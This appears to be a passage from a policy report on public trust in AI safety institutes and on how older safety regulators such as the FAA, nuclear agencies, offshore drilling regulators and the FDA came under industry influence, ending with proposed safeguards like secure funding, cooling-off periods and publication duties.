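The institute is strongest on technical skill, which developers care about most and can judge best. Performance is harder to demonstrate to the public, because success means an attack didn't happen. Parts of its reputation can also conflict, since live monitoring and tighter internet access improve its procedure but leave less time to test each model. A body known only for its skill has a weak defence if accused of using that skill on the industry's behalf.

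### What pollsters have asked

None of the surveys cited here names UK AISI, the US centre or the EU AI Office, so public trust in these three bodies is in effect unmeasured. The nearest evidence is an Australian online poll of 2,010 adults in January 2026, commissioned by a group that campaigns for AI rules and reported in Safe AI Campaign's *Australian attitudes towards AI regulation* (2026). Only 9 per cent of respondents, and 2 per cent of those aged 60 or over, had heard anything about recent announcements on the Australian AI Safety Institute or the National AI Plan.

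The pollsters then described the institute as intended to "keep people safe from AI" and to support "fair, transparent, and responsible AI use". Given that description, 57 per cent expected it to be effective, though only 12 per cent said "very effective". These answers reflect hope more than trust, because the wording was favourable and respondents had no record to judge.

Low awareness also makes trust hard to track. If 9 per cent of a sample of 2,010 had heard of a body, only about 180 people could give an informed answer, and the margin of error on the trust figure would be about 7 percentage points. A ten-point fall between two such surveys could be due to chance.

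American pollsters have mostly asked about the government as a whole. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults in February and published the results on regulation in *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026). Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* (2026) covers 1,330 people surveyed at about the same time. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports a June poll of 1,690 adults, and its *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) gives the figures by party. *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the progressive polling project Navigator Research, covers October. The 2025 figures come from Gallup, as listed by the advocacy group Public Citizen.

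| View, as a percentage of US adults | Source | All | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, 2024 | Pew | 62 | 54 | 70 |
| The same, February 2026 | Pew | 67 | 74 | 61 |
| Little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly, February 2026 | Pew | 59 | 65 | 53 |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI, February–March 2026 | Annenberg | 65 | 77 | 53 |
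| Want more regulation of AI, October 2026 | Navigator | 66 | 74 | 61 |
| Keep safety rules even if AI develops more slowly, 2025 | Gallup | 80 | 88 | 79 |
| Require independent review of the most powerful systems before release, June 2026 | Verasight | 89 | 91 | 87 |

The parties differ by 13 points on confidence in the government but by only 4 on support for independent review. That is encouraging for testing bodies, but people were endorsing an idea rather than a real body, which has a budget, a minister and accidents on its record.

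Poll results also depend on whether respondents are asked to choose between the government and a company. Most Americans lack confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI, yet Verasight found that 49 per cent would give it the final say in a safety dispute with a company, while 16 per cent would give it to the company. During the June dispute over Anthropic's models, 30 per cent trusted the government more to judge whether the model was safe, 14 per cent trusted Anthropic more, and 56 per cent said they didn't know enough. Republicans preferred the government by 38 per cent to 9 per cent.

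When Navigator asked respondents to pick the three entities they would trust most to regulate AI, 48 per cent chose independent experts outside government and industry, 33 per cent chose a new federal agency and 21 per cent chose AI companies. Seventeen per cent trusted none of the options. By this measure, the US centre would start at a disadvantage simply because it is part of the government.

Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026), in *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, surveyed 2,000 US adults in March and April 2025. When asked how important it was that a responsible entity monitor the most capable systems, 78 per cent gave a rating of 6 or more out of 10. But when asked whom they would trust most to "manage and operate" such systems, more people chose "none of the above" than any other answer. Of those who picked a form of governance, more than half chose a multinational or a public-private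 partnership. Because the question was about operating these systems rather than testing them, the result is only weak evidence of what people would want from a safety body.

Voluntary testing has less support than compulsory testing. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a June survey of 1,007 likely voters by the AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation. Respondents preferred required review to voluntary review by 65 per cent to 22, and government-led standards to company-led ones by 62 to 24.

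British polling shows a similar pattern. Mr Branding's *Only 44% Of UK Public Trust Tech Companies* (2025) reports that Ada Lovelace Institute polling in December 2025 found 89 per cent support for an independent AI regulator, which UK AISI is not. People don't necessarily want experts to decide alone, either. In a survey described in TechRound's *Public Don't Trust Tech Companies, Reports Find*, only 20 per cent would leave decisions about AI in public services to technical specialists, while 52 per cent wanted the public involved first.

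These attitudes don't hold everywhere. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, which draws on surveys in more than 30 countries, found that people in Southeast Asia trusted their own governments most to regulate AI, while Europeans and North Americans were more sceptical.

### What moves trust

The change of president shifted American opinion more than anything a testing body has done. Between 2024 and February 2026, the share of Democrats with little or no confidence in the government's regulation of AI rose by 20 points, while the Republican share fell by 9. Few of these people can have been reacting to the US centre's work. A separate Pew survey from March 2025 had already found more trust among Republicans (54 per cent) than Democrats (36 per cent) (The Next Web, 2026). A body that people see as part of the administration will probably gain and lose trust with each election, however good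 its tests are.

AI hasn't yet become one party's issue. An October AP-NORC poll, reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), found that few Americans thought either party handled AI better, although 67 per cent disapproved of Trump's record on it. A testing body may still be able to avoid a partisan label.

Verasight ran a small experiment that shows how such a label could reduce support. It asked people about a proposal to transfer half of AI companies' stock to a public fund, and told a randomly chosen group that the idea came from Senator Bernie Sanders. Overall support fell from 69 to 64 per cent when he was named, a difference small enough to be chance. Among Republicans, it fell from 59 to 48 per cent. The proposal had nothing to do with testing, but the US centre's origin under Biden could similarly reduce support among Republicans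 who learn of it, and its White House ties could do the same among Democrats.

Admitting uncertainty seems to do little damage to public trust. In *The Effects of Communicating Uncertainty on Public Trust in Facts and Numbers* (2020), Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues ran five experiments with 5,780 people in total, including one on the BBC News website. Some people read a figure alone, while others also read a numerical range or a sentence saying the figure was uncertain. People noticed the uncertainty, but it only slightly reduced their trust in the number and its source, and mostly when it was expressed in words. UK AISI would therefore probably lose little trust by giving its doubling times as ranges.

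There is less evidence on how visible independence and admissions of error affect trust. None of the studies cited here reports an effect size for either in a regulator, let alone in an AI testing body. Researchers could estimate these effects cheaply by showing people the same test report with different details about who paid for the test, or with and without an account of the July accident.

Explaining how a system works may help too. In workshops run by Nesta, a British innovation charity, people tried an AI tool that takes notes for social workers. Afterwards, 74 per cent thought its benefits outweighed its risks, TechRound reports. Beforehand, only 13 per cent had been satisfied with the existing process. The two figures come from different questions and there was no comparison group, so they don't show how much the workshops changed people's minds.

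### The Food Standards Agency

Britain has rebuilt trust in a safety regulator once before. Bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), a fatal brain disease of cattle, appeared there in the 1980s. The agriculture ministry was responsible for both the farming industry and food safety, and ministers repeatedly assured people that beef was safe. In 1990 the minister, John Gummer, offered his young daughter a beefburger on camera. In March 1996 the government announced that BSE had probably caused a human form of the disease.

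The official inquiry, led by Lord Phillips, concluded in 2000 that the government had not lied. Ministers believed the risk was remote and worried that the public would overreact. But the inquiry called the reassurance campaign a mistake and found that people felt betrayed when the news came. In O'Neill's terms, officials had tried to win trust directly and neglected the evidence that would have justified it.

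Parliament created the Food Standards Agency in 1999, and it opened the following year, taking over food safety from the ministry that looked after farmers. A board, rather than a minister, runs the agency and makes its main decisions at meetings that anyone can watch. The agency can also publish its advice to ministers, so the public can see when a government ignores it.

In the agency's own regular survey, most people who know something about it say they trust it to do its job. The new structure isn't the only reason, because a different party had also come to power and the BSE epidemic was receding. The law also didn't prevent every later setback. In 2010 a new government moved the agency's work on nutrition in England to the health department. Three years later, Irish tests, not British ones, revealed horse meat in burgers on sale in Britain.

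The power to publish advice would be the easiest part for UK AISI to copy, since it requires no authority over companies. Such advice would have been most useful in cases like the launch of Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

### The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) entered the Covid-19 pandemic with a far longer record than any AI body has, then made serious mistakes. Early in 2020 it sent laboratories faulty test kits, which delayed testing for weeks, and that April it reversed its advice on masks. Its director, Rochelle Walensky, acknowledged in 2022 that its performance had not reliably met expectations. The CDC also faced political interference in 2020, when appointees in the health department pressed for changes to its weekly scientific reports.

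The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Stark Divide* (2026) reports that the share of Americans confident in the CDC as a source of trustworthy health information fell from 76 per cent in February 2024 to 67 per cent a year later and 60 per cent in February 2026. By then Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a longtime critic of vaccines, was overseeing the agency as health secretary. Its director had been fired in August 2025, and its chief medical officer had resigned.

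Confidence has since levelled off. It stood at 61 per cent among 1,904 adults in August 2026, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026), but the share who were "very confident" had dropped from 29 to 13 per cent in two years. That month, Kennedy said the administration was restoring faith in the health agencies. An Annenberg analyst replied that the centre's data showed no evidence of this.

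A health department spokesman told Scientific American that trust in public health had begun to fall before the current administration. Trust may have fallen in 2020, but Annenberg can't check this because its series begins in April 2021. An earlier fall doesn't explain the later drop, since confidence was about as high in 2024 as in 2021, though the wording of the question had changed. Annenberg attributed the 2025 drop largely to falling confidence among Democrats, who may have been reacting to the president as much as to the agency's advice.

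In the February 2026 survey of 1,650 adults, 67 per cent had confidence in career scientists at the federal health agencies, but 43 per cent had confidence in the agencies' leaders. Kathleen Hall Jamieson, who directs the Annenberg centre, told Scientific American that people seemed to have noticed a possible gap between what the scientists would say and what the leaders were saying.

Confidence in the scientists did not carry over to the agency's advice. In December 2025 the CDC stopped recommending hepatitis B vaccination for all newborns, while the American Academy of Pediatrics kept the old recommendation. If the two disagreed, 42 per cent of people would follow the paediatricians and 11 per cent the CDC. People who doubted the CDC could turn to the academy, but an American who loses faith in the US centre has no equally well-known professional body to consult about a frontier model.

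AI testers also can't count on the public to distinguish them from their leaders. People had decades to form a view of the CDC's scientists, but very few have heard of the scientists at the US centre. Now that the centre has stopped publishing, they have no way to earn a separate reputation.

### Does bad news help the tester?

Ministers who want people to adopt AI might worry that alarming test results will put the public off. The share of Britons who think AI products have more benefits than drawbacks fell from 46 per cent in 2023 to 38 per cent in 2026, according to Ipsos' *The British reserve* (2026). UK AISI was operating throughout those years, but probably too few people know of it for its reports to have caused much of the fall.

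Trust in the bodies that test AI may make people more willing to use it. In the Oxford Internet Institute's *New report calls for decisive government action*, Helen Margetts draws on a survey of 3,727 UK adults to argue that enthusiasm for AI is strongly related to trust in the public institutions that manage it. Liking AI could also make people more willing to believe that someone has it under control.

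People have more reason to trust a tester's approval if the tester is willing to publish bad results. Suppose, with invented figures, that half of all new models have a serious flaw. One tester reports the flaw in 90 per cent of flawed models and another in only 20 per cent, and neither raises false alarms. If the first tester reports no flaw, the chance that the model has one falls from 50 to 9 per cent. If the second reports none, it falls only to 44 per cent. A careful developer should therefore prefer the stricter tester, because its approval would reassure customers.

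UK AISI hasn't been able to offer that reassurance because every leading model it has tested has had major gaps. Grading named models would do more for the institute's reputation and be fairer to the better developers.

### When trust is too high

Trusting a weak body can leave people less safe than having no body at all. Suppose a hospital's own checks catch half of the serious flaws in the AI systems it buys, and official tests catch 40 per cent, independently of the hospital's checks. Together they catch 70 per cent. If the hospital trusts the official tests enough to drop its own checks, it catches only 40 per cent, down from the 50 per cent it caught before the official tests existed.

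*Reputation-Sourced Authority* argues that a good reputation makes elected politicians less able and less motivated to oversee an agency, because its supporters resist interference. Public support that would stop a minister from suppressing an AI safety body's report could also stop a committee from asking why the body's reports had become so mild. Some older regulators kept their good reputations for years while they grew too close to the companies they oversaw.

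## What happened to older safety regulators over decades?

In August 2018 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, reported in a fact sheet that deaths per 100 million passengers on US commercial flights had fallen by 95 per cent over the previous twenty years. Two months later a Boeing 737 MAX, a model the FAA had certified as safe in March 2017, crashed off Indonesia. Another crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019. The two crashes killed all 346 people on board.

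### Boeing employees doing the FAA's work

The FAA has never had enough engineers to check every part of a new airliner, so for more than 50 years it has let manufacturers' employees do some of the checking on its behalf. In 2005 it set up a programme that gave the manufacturers more authority. Boeing pays its "authorised representatives", but they are supposed to represent the FAA.

The FAA intended to hand over routine work and keep anything new or critical to safety. In 2013 it delegated 28 of the 87 certification tasks for the 737 MAX to Boeing, about a third. By November 2016 Boeing was responsible for 79 of 91, or 87 per cent, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020).

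Both crashes involved MCAS, new software that could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. It relied on a single sensor, which gave false readings on both flights. In 2012 one of Boeing's test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated wrongly in a simulator, and called the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes that pilots respond within four seconds. Four authorised representatives knew about the test. The rules didn't require them to tell the FAA, and the committee's investigators found no evidence that any of them did.

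In 2013 Boeing staff decided to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might mean more certification work and pilot training. An authorised representative agreed. In March 2016 Boeing made the software more powerful, and hours later it got the FAA's permission to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The officials who gave permission didn't learn of the change until after the first crash.

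The transport department's inspector general had already reported weaknesses in the programme in its list of challenges for 2012, and again in 2015. In February 2017, a month before the FAA certified the aircraft, three unions representing its staff warned that later audits were unlikely to catch unsafe designs the FAA had not checked in advance. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 per cent of the authorised representatives who replied said they had experienced "undue pressure".

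The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure blamed regulatory capture in its report on the 737 MAX accidents. The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report, and Republicans on the committee called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. A separate panel appointed by the transport secretary concluded in January 2020 that the certification system was effective and that delegation should continue.

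The case for capture at the FAA is stronger, by Carpenter and Moss's standard, than in anything yet known about AI testing. Oversight moved towards Boeing's interest, and industry helped to move it. In 2012 a Boeing employee co-chaired the committee whose recommendations led the FAA to expand delegation. Her co-chair, the FAA manager Ali Bahrami, later worked for the aerospace industry's trade association and then returned to run aviation safety at the FAA. Senior FAA managers also overruled their own specialists in Boeing's favour on at least two other safety questions. But some of what looks like capture was policy that elected politicians had chosen, since Congress had authorised delegation and repeatedly asked for faster certification. Aviation authorities in other countries delegate too.

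In December 2020 Congress made manufacturers disclose more about safety-critical systems and gave the FAA more say over who acts on its behalf. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a nearly new 737 MAX in flight. Investigators concluded in 2025 that Boeing had failed to train and supervise its workers adequately, and that the FAA's ineffective oversight had contributed to the accident. A few months later the FAA resumed letting Boeing issue some of the final safety certificates for its own new aircraft.

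### Promoting and policing nuclear power

A 1954 law required the US Atomic Energy Commission to both promote and regulate civil nuclear power. Its commissioners knew that strict rules would raise costs for the industry they were trying to create. In the mid-1960s, a study for the commission estimated that a severe reactor accident could kill 45,000 people. The commission didn't release the study until 1973. By then, public hearings had revealed that some of the commission's own experts doubted whether emergency cooling systems would work.

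Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974. A new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which opened in January 1975, took over regulating nuclear power, and a separate agency took over promoting it. Four years later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The presidential inquiry led by John Kemeny (1979) found that an "old promotional philosophy" still influenced the NRC's practices. It concluded that the NRC, with its existing organisation, staff and attitudes, could not ensure an acceptable level of safety. Congress had changed the agency's legal duties, but many of its staff had come from the old commission and kept their habits.

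The NRC became much stricter after the accident, but not permanently. In 2001 it suspected cracks in the reactor at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio but let the owner delay an inspection by several weeks. When workers inspected the reactor, they found that acid had eaten through the steel lid of its vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining. The NRC's inspector general reported in 2002 that the agency had agreed to wait largely because it wanted to spare the company the cost of an early shutdown.

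Japan kept the promotion and regulation of nuclear power together for much longer. Its Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, founded in 2001, was part of the economy ministry, which promoted the industry. Officials moved between the agency and the ministry. In March 2011 a tsunami cut the power at the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three reactors melted down.

The Japanese parliament's independent commission, led by Kiyoshi Kurokawa, called the Fukushima nuclear accident "manmade" in 2012 and blamed collusion among the government, the regulators and the plant's owner, TEPCO. It found that the nuclear safety agency and TEPCO had known since 2006 that a tsunami could cause a total loss of power at the site. The agency neither ordered changes nor told the public. TEPCO had resisted new rules through the electricity industry's federation, partly because they might interrupt its operations and weaken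 its position in lawsuits. The commission therefore had evidence of what the industry wanted and what it did to get it, which most accusations of capture lack.

A new Nuclear Regulation Authority took over in September 2012, outside the economy ministry and with commissioners on fixed terms. It has been much tougher, and in 2024 it refused to let a reactor at Tsuruga restart because of a possible active fault beneath it, the first such refusal under the new rules. But in 2023 the government gave the economy ministry control over how long reactors may operate. The commissioners approved the related changes to their own rules by four to one, and the dissenter, Akira Ishiwatari, said the changes did nothing for safety.

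### Oil revenue and offshore safety

The US Minerals Management Service, created in 1982, leased the seabed to oil companies, collected the government's share of their income and regulated the safety of their rigs. That share came to billions of dollars a year, and Congress and successive presidents wanted more of it, while nobody in government had a similar reason to ask for more inspections.

On 20 April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig killed 11 workers and began the largest offshore oil spill in American history. The presidential commission on the spill found in *Deep Water* (2011) that revenue had taken priority over safety for years at the Minerals Management Service, the federal regulator of offshore drilling. The service's budget had shrunk in the 1990s while companies moved into deeper and more dangerous water. An internal review had found about one inspector for every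 54 facilities in the Gulf of Mexico, compared with one for every five on the Pacific coast. Its rules didn't require the pressure test that the rig's crew misread shortly before the explosion.

The Interior Department's inspector general also reported in 2008 that staff who sold the government's oil had accepted gifts from oil companies, and had taken drugs and had sex with company employees. In 2010 he reported that companies had paid for inspectors in Louisiana to go on hunting trips and to a football game. One inspector had inspected a company's platforms four times while negotiating a job with it.

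These scandals explain little about the explosion. The staff in the first report handled revenue, not safety, and most of the gifts in the second dated from before 2007. The service's failure to require safety plans is better evidence of capture. In 1991 it proposed requiring every operator to have a formal plan for managing safety, but companies objected, and the plans stayed voluntary until after the spill.

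In *Captured by Disaster?* (2014), a chapter in Carpenter and Moss's book, Christopher Carrigan argues that the service wasn't captured, but was expanding domestic production and bringing in money as elected politicians of both parties had asked. If he is right, stricter rules on gifts and jobs would have changed little. Both explanations could be true, since companies had also lobbied those politicians, but they suggest different remedies.

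The government split the service into three bodies by October 2011, one each for leasing, revenue and safety. This separated the conflicting duties but did not supply the missing expertise. Five years after the split began, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, reported that reorganisation had still not fixed long-standing weaknesses in how the new safety bureau investigated accidents and enforced its rules.

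### Drug reviews paid for by drug companies

A company that wants to sell a new medicine in the United States pays the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) a fee, now more than $4 million for a typical application with clinical data. Congress introduced these fees in 1992, after complaints from drug companies and from AIDS patients who were dying while they waited for reviews. The fees now cover roughly two-thirds of the cost of the FDA's work on human medicines.

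In return, the FDA promised to meet deadlines. It first aimed to decide on most ordinary applications within 12 months and urgent ones within 6, and later cut the 12 months to 10. A company pays the fee whether or not the FDA approves its drug, so the fee doesn't buy approval. The industry has influence mainly when the programme is renewed. The law expires every five years, and the FDA negotiates its targets with the industry before Congress votes on renewal. Officials who displeased the whole industry could face a hard negotiation over the money that pays their staff.

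The GAO found in 2002 that the median approval time for ordinary new drugs had fallen from about 27 months in 1993 to about 14 in 2001. In *Approval Times for New Drugs* (2003), Daniel Carpenter and colleagues concluded that the number of reviewers explained the faster approvals better than the source of their pay did, so hiring the same number with taxpayer money would presumably have worked as well.

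It is harder to tell whether faster reviews made drugs less safe. The GAO compared drugs approved in the eight years before and after the fees began. The share later withdrawn for safety reasons rose from 3.10 to 3.47 per cent, a difference of one drug in about 270, which could easily be chance. But withdrawals are rare, and lesser harms may not lead to one. In *The Risk We Bear* (2008), the economist Mary Olson instead used reports of serious side effects and found more of them for drugs that were reviewed faster.

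Review deadlines may affect drug safety more than review speed does. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter et al., 2012) showed that FDA drug approvals began to cluster just before the deadlines. Drugs approved in that rush had more withdrawals, severe warnings and safety alerts than other drugs. FDA staff had disputed the data behind an earlier version of the finding, and Carpenter's team corrected some of the data. Reviewers may also take until the deadline to decide harder cases, so the rush might not have caused all the later problems.

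In *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (2017), Nicholas Downing and colleagues followed 222 drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. Of these, 71 later had a safety problem serious enough for a withdrawal, a boxed warning or a public alert. Such problems were 1.9 times as frequent among drugs approved close to their deadline as among other drugs. However, they were less than half as frequent among drugs reviewed in under 200 days as among those that took longer. Some drugs can be reviewed quickly because the evidence for them is good.

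Even if faster reviews caused some harm, patients might still have gained overall. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (2008) that quicker access to medicines under the fee programme saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. They put the years lost to drugs later withdrawn at 56,000, a deliberately high estimate. That figure left out less serious side effects and drugs that didn't work, but total losses would have to be two and a half times as large to cancel even the lower estimate of the gain.

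Together, these studies don't show that the industry captured the FDA. The industry got the faster reviews it wanted, but many patients wanted them too. The limits on how the FDA could spend the fees are better evidence of industry influence. At first Congress let the agency spend them only on reviewing new drugs, not on monitoring those already on sale. In 2004, five years after approval, Merck withdrew its painkiller Vioxx because of heart attacks and strokes, and in 2007 Congress gave the FDA more money and stronger powers to monitor drugs after approval. A regulator funded to meet one target can neglect its unfunded duties, even if its individual decisions are honest.

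### Two bodies that could only advise

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to explain new technologies to its members. The office had no power over companies or agencies. A board with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans oversaw it. Its staff produced around 750 reports in more than two decades, on subjects from acid rain to missile defence.

Republicans won both chambers of Congress in 1994 and promised to cut spending, starting with Congress's own. They stopped funding the Office of Technology Assessment, which cost about $22 million a year, and it closed in September 1995. Some of them thought it leaned towards the Democrats, partly because of its sceptical 1984 report on President Reagan's missile shield. Others complained that its studies often took longer than the debates they were supposed to inform.

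In *The Politics of Expertise in Congress* (1996), the political scientist Bruce Bimber argued that the Office of Technology Assessment had made itself neutral to survive among politicians who disagreed. This worked for two decades, but it also meant that no party or committee regarded the office as its own when Congress cut its funding. The office lost its staff and budget without any industry having captured it. Congress never repealed the law that created it, so it still exists on paper.

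The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which has operated since 1967, also lacks regulatory power. It investigates plane crashes and serious accidents on railways, roads, pipelines and water, determines the probable cause and recommends changes, but it can't order anyone to make them. It was part of the Department of Transportation, which regulated the same industries, until Congress made it fully independent in 1975. The board says that recipients have adopted more than 80 per cent of its recommendations, though this figure counts easy and difficult changes equally.

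Several features of the board's work help explain its survival. It investigates events that have already happened, so it is hard to accuse it of inventing a danger. It asks a narrow question about each accident and publishes much of the evidence along with its answer. The transport secretary must reply to its recommendations within 90 days, so the public can see when they are ignored.

American law also keeps the board's conclusions about the cause of an accident out of lawsuits for damages. This lowers G, a company's gain from silence in the collusion condition discussed earlier, because plaintiffs can't use those conclusions directly to win money from it. The company can still lose a lot, since lawyers can use the facts the board's staff collect and customers can read the report.

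The board depends on industry too. Manufacturers and airlines supply specialists to its investigations, because often nobody else knows the equipment as well. A RAND Corporation study, *Safety in the Skies* (2000), warned that this creates a conflict of interest when the same companies expect to be sued. But the board can exclude them. In June 2024, after Boeing staff discussed the investigation of the blown-out panel with reporters, the board cut off the company's access to its investigative information. It could do this because it can subpoena documents and witnesses and didn't need Boeing's consent to continue.

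The board's frank reports haven't always brought quick results. From 1970 it urged railways to adopt systems that automatically stop trains before a collision. Congress didn't require them until 2008, after a crash in California killed 25 people, and the railways finished installing them in 2020. The board's independence has also become less certain. In May 2025 the White House dismissed its vice-chair, Alvin Brown, before his term ended, although the law allows removal only for specific failings.

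### Do regulators decline with age?

Bernstein predicted that regulatory commissions start out zealous and gradually come to protect the industry they regulate. If regulators decline steadily, most serious failures should happen at old agencies.

| Regulator | Began | Failure | Age at failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Nuclear Regulatory Commission | 1975 | Three Mile Island, 1979 | 4 years |
| Japan's Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency | 2001 | Fukushima, 2011 | 10 years |
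| US Minerals Management Service | 1982 | Deepwater Horizon, 2010 | 28 years |
| US Federal Aviation Administration | 1958 | 737 MAX crashes, 2018–2019 | About 60 years |

The ages range from 4 to about 60, with no obvious pattern. Bernstein could fairly object that the two youngest regulators weren't really new, since both inherited staff and habits. Counted from the 1954 law, American regulation of civil nuclear power was 25 years old at the time of Three Mile Island. But on that count the conflict of interest was also present from the start, so there was no early period of zeal to decline from. The same is true of the Minerals Management Service.

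These regulators also became both stricter and looser over time. American nuclear regulation became stricter after 1979, looser by 2001 and stricter again after Davis-Besse. The FDA, which dates from 1906, gained the power in 1962 to demand proof that drugs work, after thalidomide had caused birth defects around the world. An accident brings back the public attention that Bernstein thought would fade, and oversight tightens for a while.

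Bernstein was more accurate about how regulators come to depend on industry. The FAA needed help from Boeing's engineers to understand the company's aircraft, and Japanese officials knew less about reactors than the companies running them. As technology grows more complex, a regulator of any age can become dependent in this way.

A good safety record makes the problem harder to notice. Suppose weaker oversight doubles the rate of major accidents from one every ten years to one every five. The chance of five years without a major accident falls from 61 to 37 per cent (e^(−0.5) and e^(−1)). Such a period is therefore only about 1.6 times as likely under the stronger oversight, so it is weak evidence that oversight is strong. American airlines had only one passenger death from 2010 to 2018, the same years in which Boeing took over most of the certification tasks for the 737 MAX.

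### How far the comparison goes

Regulators that oversaw famous disasters are a biased sample of all regulators. Suppose industry has captured 20 of 100 regulators, and a disaster happens under half of the captured ones but a tenth of the others. There would then be 10 disasters under captured regulators and 8 under the others. Someone who studied only the disasters would find capture in 56 per cent of cases, although the true rate is 20 per cent. Inquiries add to the bias, because investigators who know the outcome can pick out the one ignored warning that mattered from hundreds that came to nothing.

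Studying industries instead of disasters avoids part of this problem. In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues compared nine auditing regimes, including those for aircraft certification, medical software and company accounts. Public bodies did more of the auditing themselves where risks were severe, information was sensitive and a few companies dominated the market. Stein and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure how well the regimes worked or show what caused the differences. A regime can also be less public in practice than it appears, since aviation had heavy public involvement, yet Boeing still did most of the certification tasks for the 737 MAX.

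The older technologies also changed slowly. The 737 MAX was the twelfth variant of an aircraft first certified in 1967, and inspectors could build up decades of experience with the type. An AI tester may have a few weeks with a model that its developer will replace within the year. A nuclear regulator that loses its best engineers can rebuild its knowledge of the same reactors, but what departing AI testers know would soon be out of date anyway. Because models change so quickly, a lost testing team is easier to replace in one respect, but a safety body can also fall behind much faster than the FAA did.

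Most of the older regulators oversaw domestic industries with many companies. The FDA deals with hundreds of drug makers, so it can refuse one without endangering its programme. Boeing is the only American manufacturer of large airliners, which makes the FAA the closest match for a body that depends on two or three AI developers. But the FAA could withhold a certificate, which UK AISI can't do, and British ministers have much less power over American AI developers than the US government has over Boeing.

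Finally, a crash or an oil spill is hard to hide, and it usually leads to an inquiry with the power to demand documents. Such inquiries revealed much of what is known about how the older regulators failed. If an AI model helped a criminal write malicious code, investigators might never learn which model it was, let alone whether an official tester had been too lenient with it.

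## Which safeguards work, and what do they cost?

A national AI safety body needs safeguards that expose its failings before a disaster leads to an inquiry. Almost nobody has tried them on such a body, so most of the evidence comes from finance, medicine, public forecasting and pollution control.

### Secure funding

A yearly budget lets ministers punish a safety body without announcing it, and gives testers a reason to look for more secure jobs. Funding fixed for five years or more would reduce both problems, though the government could not spend that money elsewhere.

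An endowment is the most secure arrangement, but it is expensive. A fund earning a real return of 3 per cent would need £2.2 billion to pay UK AISI's £66 million a year for ever. A trust meant to run out after a set period costs less. Meta set up an irrevocable trust for its Oversight Board, which hears appeals against Meta's decisions to remove or keep posts. The trust's initial funding was $130 million over six years (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026, *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*). Meta has topped it up since, so the board still depends on the company's goodwill.

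An industry levy would move the cost to developers. Kalkar and colleagues favour a legally mandatory fee set by rule, like the one American public companies pay to fund the board that oversees their auditors. The industry would have less influence over such a fee than over the FDA's, which the agency renegotiates with drug companies every five years. But very few companies would pay an AI levy. If five developers shared UK AISI's budget equally, each would owe £13.2 million, and if one left Britain, the institute would lose a fifth of its income unless the others made up the difference.

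A hostile appointee can refuse even guaranteed funding. Congress let the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US regulator, draw its money from the Federal Reserve so that it wouldn't depend on yearly votes. In February 2025 the bureau's acting head, Russell Vought, told the Federal Reserve that he would not take the next instalment. A funding guarantee should therefore pay out automatically, though even that wouldn't stop a minister from telling the body what to test.

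### Cooling-off periods and shares

A cooling-off period makes a future job less useful as a favour to a tester, because a job two years away is worth less than one next month. It also gives the tester's inside knowledge time to become outdated, and in AI even a six-month wait would be long enough for much of it.

Paying departing staff to wait before they join a developer is affordable. If UK AISI lost 50 people a year, half of them to developers, and paid each of those 25 its top salary of £145,000 a year for six months, it would cost £1.8 million, under 3 per cent of its budget. The larger problem is that restrictions on later jobs make recruitment harder. In *What Do Revolving-Door Laws Do?* (2012), the economists Marc Law and Cheryl Long compared American state utility commissioners with and without these restrictions. Commissioners in states with restrictions were less likely to take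 private jobs afterwards, but they also had less expertise and served for shorter periods.

Some officials accept lower pay to avoid restrictions on their later employment. Certain US federal restrictions apply only above a salary threshold, and *Closing the Revolving Door* (Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao, 2022) found that many officials' pay bunched just below it. In the agencies where this was most common, about a third of the regulators gave up 5 per cent of their potential pay to stay under the threshold. A safety body should therefore base its restrictions on the work people do, not on what they earn. Staff who decide the wording and timing of reports need the longest waiting period, because leniency is most likely in those decisions.

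A company can also get round a ban by hiring the official through a consultancy, so somebody has to enforce it. The committee that advised on British ministers' and senior officials' new jobs until October 2025 could not punish anyone who ignored its advice.

Equity is easier to deal with. Kalkar and colleagues support recusing anyone who owns shares in the company under test, or whose immediate family does. This rule wouldn't cover a stake in a rival, or shares that come with a job the tester hopes to get later.

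### A duty to publish on time

A duty to publish makes it harder for a safety body to stay silent, whatever the reason, so it protects the body from both companies and ministers. Britain's official economic forecaster, the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), had such a duty when the chancellor, Kwasi Kwarteng, announced large tax cuts in September 2022. The OBR had offered him a forecast, but he went ahead without one. Investors noticed the missing forecast, and it became part of the case against his plan as the government's borrowing costs jumped. The duty didn't stop Kwarteng, but it had led people to expect a forecast, so going without one hurt him. Parliament has since required the OBR to assess any tax or spending measure of that size.

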